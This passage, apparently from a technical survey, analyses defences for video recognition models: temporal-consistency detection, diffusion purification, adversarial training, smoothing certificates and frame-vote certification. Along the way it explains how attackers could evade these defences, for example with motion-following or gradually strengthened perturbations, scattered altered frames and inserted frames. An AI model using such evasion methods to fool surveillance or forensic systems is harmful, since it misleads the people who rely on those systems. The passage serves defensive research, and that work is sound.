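AdvIT, a detector from 2019, looks for perturbed frames by checking their consistency over time. It uses optical flow to build a version of the current frame from earlier ones, then compares the model's outputs on this version and the actual frame. A large difference between the outputs suggests an attack.

The check works best if the perturbation changes from frame to frame. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely perturbations follow a video's motion. With δ_t for the perturbation of frame t and W for the step that moves the previous perturbation along the optical flow, their measure is

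$$\text{NFC}=1-\frac{\lVert W(\delta_{t-1})-\delta_t\rVert_2}{\lVert\delta_t\rVert_2}.$$

A value of 1 means that the perturbation moves exactly with the scene. Random noise scored −0.53 and CAVALRY-V scored 0.84, so CAVALRY-V's mismatch was only 16 per cent of the perturbation's size. A frame built from perturbed neighbours would therefore carry almost the same perturbation as the real frame, and the model might give the same wrong output for both. In the storeroom clip, the check would be most likely to work at frame 48, where the preceding frames are still clean. An adaptive attacker could start with a weak perturbation and strengthen it gradually.

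### Cleaning a video with a diffusion model

VideoPure uses a diffusion model, a generator that learned to turn noise into video, to remove perturbations. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the clip into a smaller representation, z₀.
2. The system partly replaces the clip's detail with noise over six steps. It predicts this noise from the first frame and copies it to all the others, which helps preserve the video's structure without reproducing the perturbation.
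3. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step. The system adjusts the estimate at each step to move it away from the original input and make neighbouring frames agree.
4. The video recognition model classifies the seven resulting versions, and the most common answer wins.

For the adjustment in the third step, VideoPure minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{spa}}=-\lVert z_0-z_0^*\rVert_2,\qquad L_{\text{temp}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\lVert \text{Warp}(z_0^*(i+1),O(i))-z_0^*(i)\rVert_1 .$$

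Here z₀* is the cleaned estimate and O(i) is the optical flow between frames i and i + 1. The first loss decreases with distance from the possibly perturbed input. The second uses the flow to align each frame with the one before it and penalises any remaining difference.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on SlowFast, a convolutional model, and on a Non-local network, which adds an attention-like operation to a convolutional model. Neither is a transformer. The table gives the Non-local network's percentage accuracy on 101 short action clips with perturbations of at most 4/255. TT is an attack designed for video that combines gradients from several frame orders. DiffPure is an older diffusion defence, used here with the same video generator as VideoPure. "Known" means the attack takes the defence into account.

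| Defence | Unaltered | PGD, unknown | PGD, known | TT, unknown | TT, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8.9 | – | 11.8 | – |
| JPEG compression | 99 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Shuffling the frames | 95 | 84.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 9.9 |
| DiffPure | 94 | 88.2 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 62.4 |
| VideoPure | 96 | 94.1 | 100 | 55.4 | 80.2 |

Testing a defence only with an uninformed attacker can be misleading. With shuffled frames, accuracy fell from 84.1 to 12.9 per cent once the attack accounted for the shuffling. VideoPure's results raise a different concern, because its accuracy was higher under the informed PGD attack than on unaltered video, and higher under the informed TT attack than under the uninformed one. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the uninformed attack, so VideoPure's accuracy against a fully informed attacker can't exceed 55.4 per cent in these tests.

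The informed attacks were probably weak because they used the wrong gradients. They treated the cleaned video as equal to the input, but VideoPure deliberately moves the two apart. Accuracy under the informed PGD attack was 69.3 per cent without either loss and 100 per cent with the first loss alone. That jump suggests the distorted gradients described earlier more than real robustness.

VideoPure kept between 55.4 and 66.0 per cent accuracy under the most successful attack in each of the four combinations of model and dataset, compared with 39.6 to 54.0 per cent for DiffPure and less than 9 per cent for the undefended models. Choosing the most successful attack separately for each video would lower the defended figures further.

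The motion loss contributed little. Adding it made no difference under PGD. Under TT, it raised accuracy from 51.4 to 55.4 per cent (four clips) against the uninformed attacker but lowered it from 82.2 to 80.2 per cent (two clips) against the informed one.

VideoPure took 8.5 seconds to clean a 32-frame clip on one graphics card, compared with 37.8 seconds for DiffPure. At the storeroom camera's frame rate, 32 frames last 6.4 seconds, so on that hardware VideoPure could not clean video as fast as the camera records it. VideoPure also depends on closely spaced frames, which sparse sampling removes, as Zhu and colleagues found with video-language models. It is also unlikely to remove an inserted natural clip, because the clip already looks like ordinary video. A forensic examiner should keep the original file, because cleaning can erase faint traces of forgery.

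### Training on attacked videos

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the input. For each training video x with the correct answer y, the trainer looks for the most harmful permitted perturbation δ, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the error it causes:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training can only approximate the inner maximum, usually with PGD. If PGD takes ten steps, each model update requires about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. Jiang and colleagues cite this extra computation as one reason why research on adversarial training for video remains limited.

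With video-language models, developers can restrict the training to the vision encoder. Zhu and colleagues name FARE and SimCLIP, which fine-tune CLIP on perturbed pictures and leave the language model unchanged. An encoder can learn this kind of stability without labels if the trainer minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\lVert\phi_\theta(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\rVert_2^2\Big],$$

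where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ_θ the new one. The features of a perturbed frame should then stay close to those of the clean frame. Because the encoder processes each frame separately, this protection does not depend on how many frames the attacker perturbs. Small remaining errors could still add up if they all point in the same direction.

According to Jiang and colleagues, adversarial training substantially improves resistance to known attacks, but lowers accuracy on unperturbed data and protects poorly against new kinds of attack. Accuracy can fall because the training discourages a model from using faint evidence. Suppose a video generator leaves a trace that changes pixel values by two steps on the 0–255 scale. An attacker allowed to change them by up to eight steps can erase the trace from a forgery or add it to genuine footage. A detector trained against this attacker learns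 to ignore the trace, even though the trace would reveal forgeries in unperturbed files. Accuracy falls less when the task is to detect a man at the door, because a man changes the picture by far more than eight steps.

Adversarial training gives limited protection against new attacks because its objective covers only perturbations up to ε. A patch or an inserted clip lies far outside that limit. Even against bounded perturbations, the gain can be modest, as in the segmentation tests by Gebremedhin and colleagues. Robustly trained networks can also help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues used one while developing their perturbations because they expected its smoother features to help the attack transfer to other models.

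### Certificates for small noise

None of these results rules out a better attack, but a certificate proves that no change to a given input within a stated limit can alter the answer.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives such a proof for small changes to images. The system adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. Let p_A be a lower bound on that class's probability, p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The answer cannot change if the perturbation's ℓ2 size, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, is less than

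$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. More noise can increase R, but it also makes the image harder to recognise.

*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to UCF-101, a dataset of human action videos. The system cuts each video into overlapping sub-videos of 64 or 128 frames, adds noise and combines the predictions. The underlying classifier was about 86 per cent accurate without noise. In the paper's plots, certified accuracy (the share of videos with a correct and certified answer) is higher than with ordinary smoothing, but the paper gives no table for video and calls the certified radii "still somewhat low". Adding noise often caused a catastrophic loss of accuracy. Memory requirements also limited the system to 1,000 noisy samples per certificate, compared with 100,000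 for images.

The number of samples limits the certified radius. Even if all 1,000 samples agree, the radius is at most about 2.3σ at the printed failure probability of 0.001 per cent. At σ = 1, the highest noise level tested, that is 2.3 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing all 752,640 values in the storeroom's five manipulated frames by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 27. A radius of 2.3 would allow a change to each of those values of only about two thirds of one step on the 0–255 scale, so it could not certify against a replaced segment.

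The certificates may also be weaker than reported. The printed algorithm cuts the video into sub-videos and then adds separate noise to each. If a perturbed frame appears in four sub-videos, averaging partly cancels the noise but not the perturbation. Measured over all four copies, the perturbation is twice as large as in the original video, so the standard proof guarantees only half the stated radius. With k copies, it guarantees the stated radius divided by √k. The same concern applies to the image results, where Joshi and colleagues report much larger radii than ordinary smoothing gives.

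### Counting votes

Voting can protect against segments that change completely. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the method for images. A classifier receives many versions of a picture, each showing only one region, and its prediction for each version counts as one vote. A patch can affect only the votes from the regions it touches.

For video, suppose the system divides the frames into fixed groups and the model judges each group separately. Answer A gets v_A votes, and the runner-up B gets v_B. An attacker who alters m groups can at worst turn m votes for A into votes for B. A still wins if

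$$v_A-m>v_B+m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad v_A-v_B>2m .$$

*A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2023) likewise compares the fewest votes the winner could receive with the most a rival could receive. The proof makes no assumption about what the altered frames show or what the attacker knows.

For example, if the storeroom clip's 100 frames are divided into 20 blocks of five, ten consecutive altered frames can touch at most three blocks, as when they run from frame 48 to frame 57. If the vote is 14 to 6, the lead of 8 is more than 2 × 3, so the winner stays the same even in the worst case, when the result becomes 11 to 9. Four altered blocks could produce a tie.

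The operator can check this condition without the original video. The original and received clips differ in at most three blocks, so a lead of more than six votes in the received clip proves that the original would have had the same winner. That winner could still be wrong, since the model could also misjudge genuine blocks.

The guarantee depends on how the system forms the groups. If group 1 contains frames 1, 21, 41, 61 and 81, group 2 contains frames 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82, and so on, then ten consecutive altered frames affect ten of the 20 groups, which could turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. Overlapping windows also need careful counting, as the table shows for ten consecutive altered frames.

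| Grouping of 100 frames | Votes | Most votes affected | Lead required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate blocks of 5 | 20 | 3 | More than 6 |
| Interleaved groups of 5 | 20 | 10 | More than 20, impossible |
| Every window of 5 consecutive frames | 96 | 14 | More than 28 |
| Every window of 64 consecutive frames | 37 | 37 | More than 74, impossible |

Voting over blocks protects less well when an attacker can scatter the altered frames. Altering four frames in four different blocks can break the guarantee for a 14-to-6 vote, and a perturbation on every frame reaches every vote. The model must also process each block in a separate run, because if blocks attend to one another, one altered block can change every other block's vote. VideoPure's vote over seven cleaned versions gives no comparable guarantee, because all seven come from the same input.

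Unlike attention, a vote gives much more protection as the video gets longer. In an hour of the storeroom's footage, ten altered frames still affect at most three of the 3,600 blocks, so a lead of seven votes is enough.

### Inserted and deleted frames

The guarantee assumes that unaltered frames stay in their blocks. If an attacker inserts one frame at the start of the clip, the first block contains the new frame and original frames 1 to 4, the second contains frames 5 to 9, and so on. Every block has changed, although 100 genuine frames remain. The model may vote the same way on the shifted blocks, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Deleting a frame has a similar effect. A system that always samples a fixed number of frames may also choose different genuine frames when the video's length changes.

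Grouping frames by timestamps that the attacker cannot alter would solve this problem for an edited file. Another solution is to vote over every window of five consecutive frames, because windows with the same frames cast the same vote wherever they appear. This works only if the model does not receive the window's position in the video and the system processes every frame.

Suppose an attacker inserts k consecutive frames into a video with windows of b frames. At most b − 1 original windows span the insertion point and disappear, while at most k + b − 1 new windows contain an inserted frame. In the worst case, all the lost votes were for A and all the new ones are for B, so A still wins if

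$$v_A-v_B>(b-1)+(k+b-1)=k+2b-2 .$$

With five-frame windows, a lead of more than 18 out of 96 votes is enough to guarantee the result against ten inserted frames. Deleting ten consecutive frames requires the same lead, because it removes up to 14 windows and creates up to four.

*MMCert* (2024) proves guarantees for an ensemble of predictions when an attacker modifies, adds or deletes a limited number of basic elements in each kind of input. It gives emotion recognition from video and sound as one possible use.

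### The context a vote gives up

Short blocks limit an attacker's influence, but a model that processes one second at a time cannot connect events that are minutes apart. Longer blocks provide more context but fewer votes. With blocks of 20 frames, the storeroom clip has five votes and ten consecutive altered frames can change two of them, so only a unanimous result is safe. With blocks of 25 frames, there are four votes, and even a unanimous result could become a tie.

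Majority voting also works badly for some questions. The man in the storeroom clip is visible in eight of the 20 blocks. Even if the model correctly classifies every block by whether it shows anyone, the vote is 12 to 8 that nobody was there.

The system could instead answer "yes" if at least four blocks show a person. Ten consecutive altered frames can change at most three block reports. If the attacker erases the man, at least five reports of him remain, and if the attacker inserts a man into an empty clip, at most three appear. Both answers are therefore correct if the model judges the unaltered blocks correctly. But a real visitor who appears only from frame 48 to frame 52 occupies two blocks, so the system misses him. Lowering the threshold to two blocks would catch him but would also let the attacker create a false visitor.
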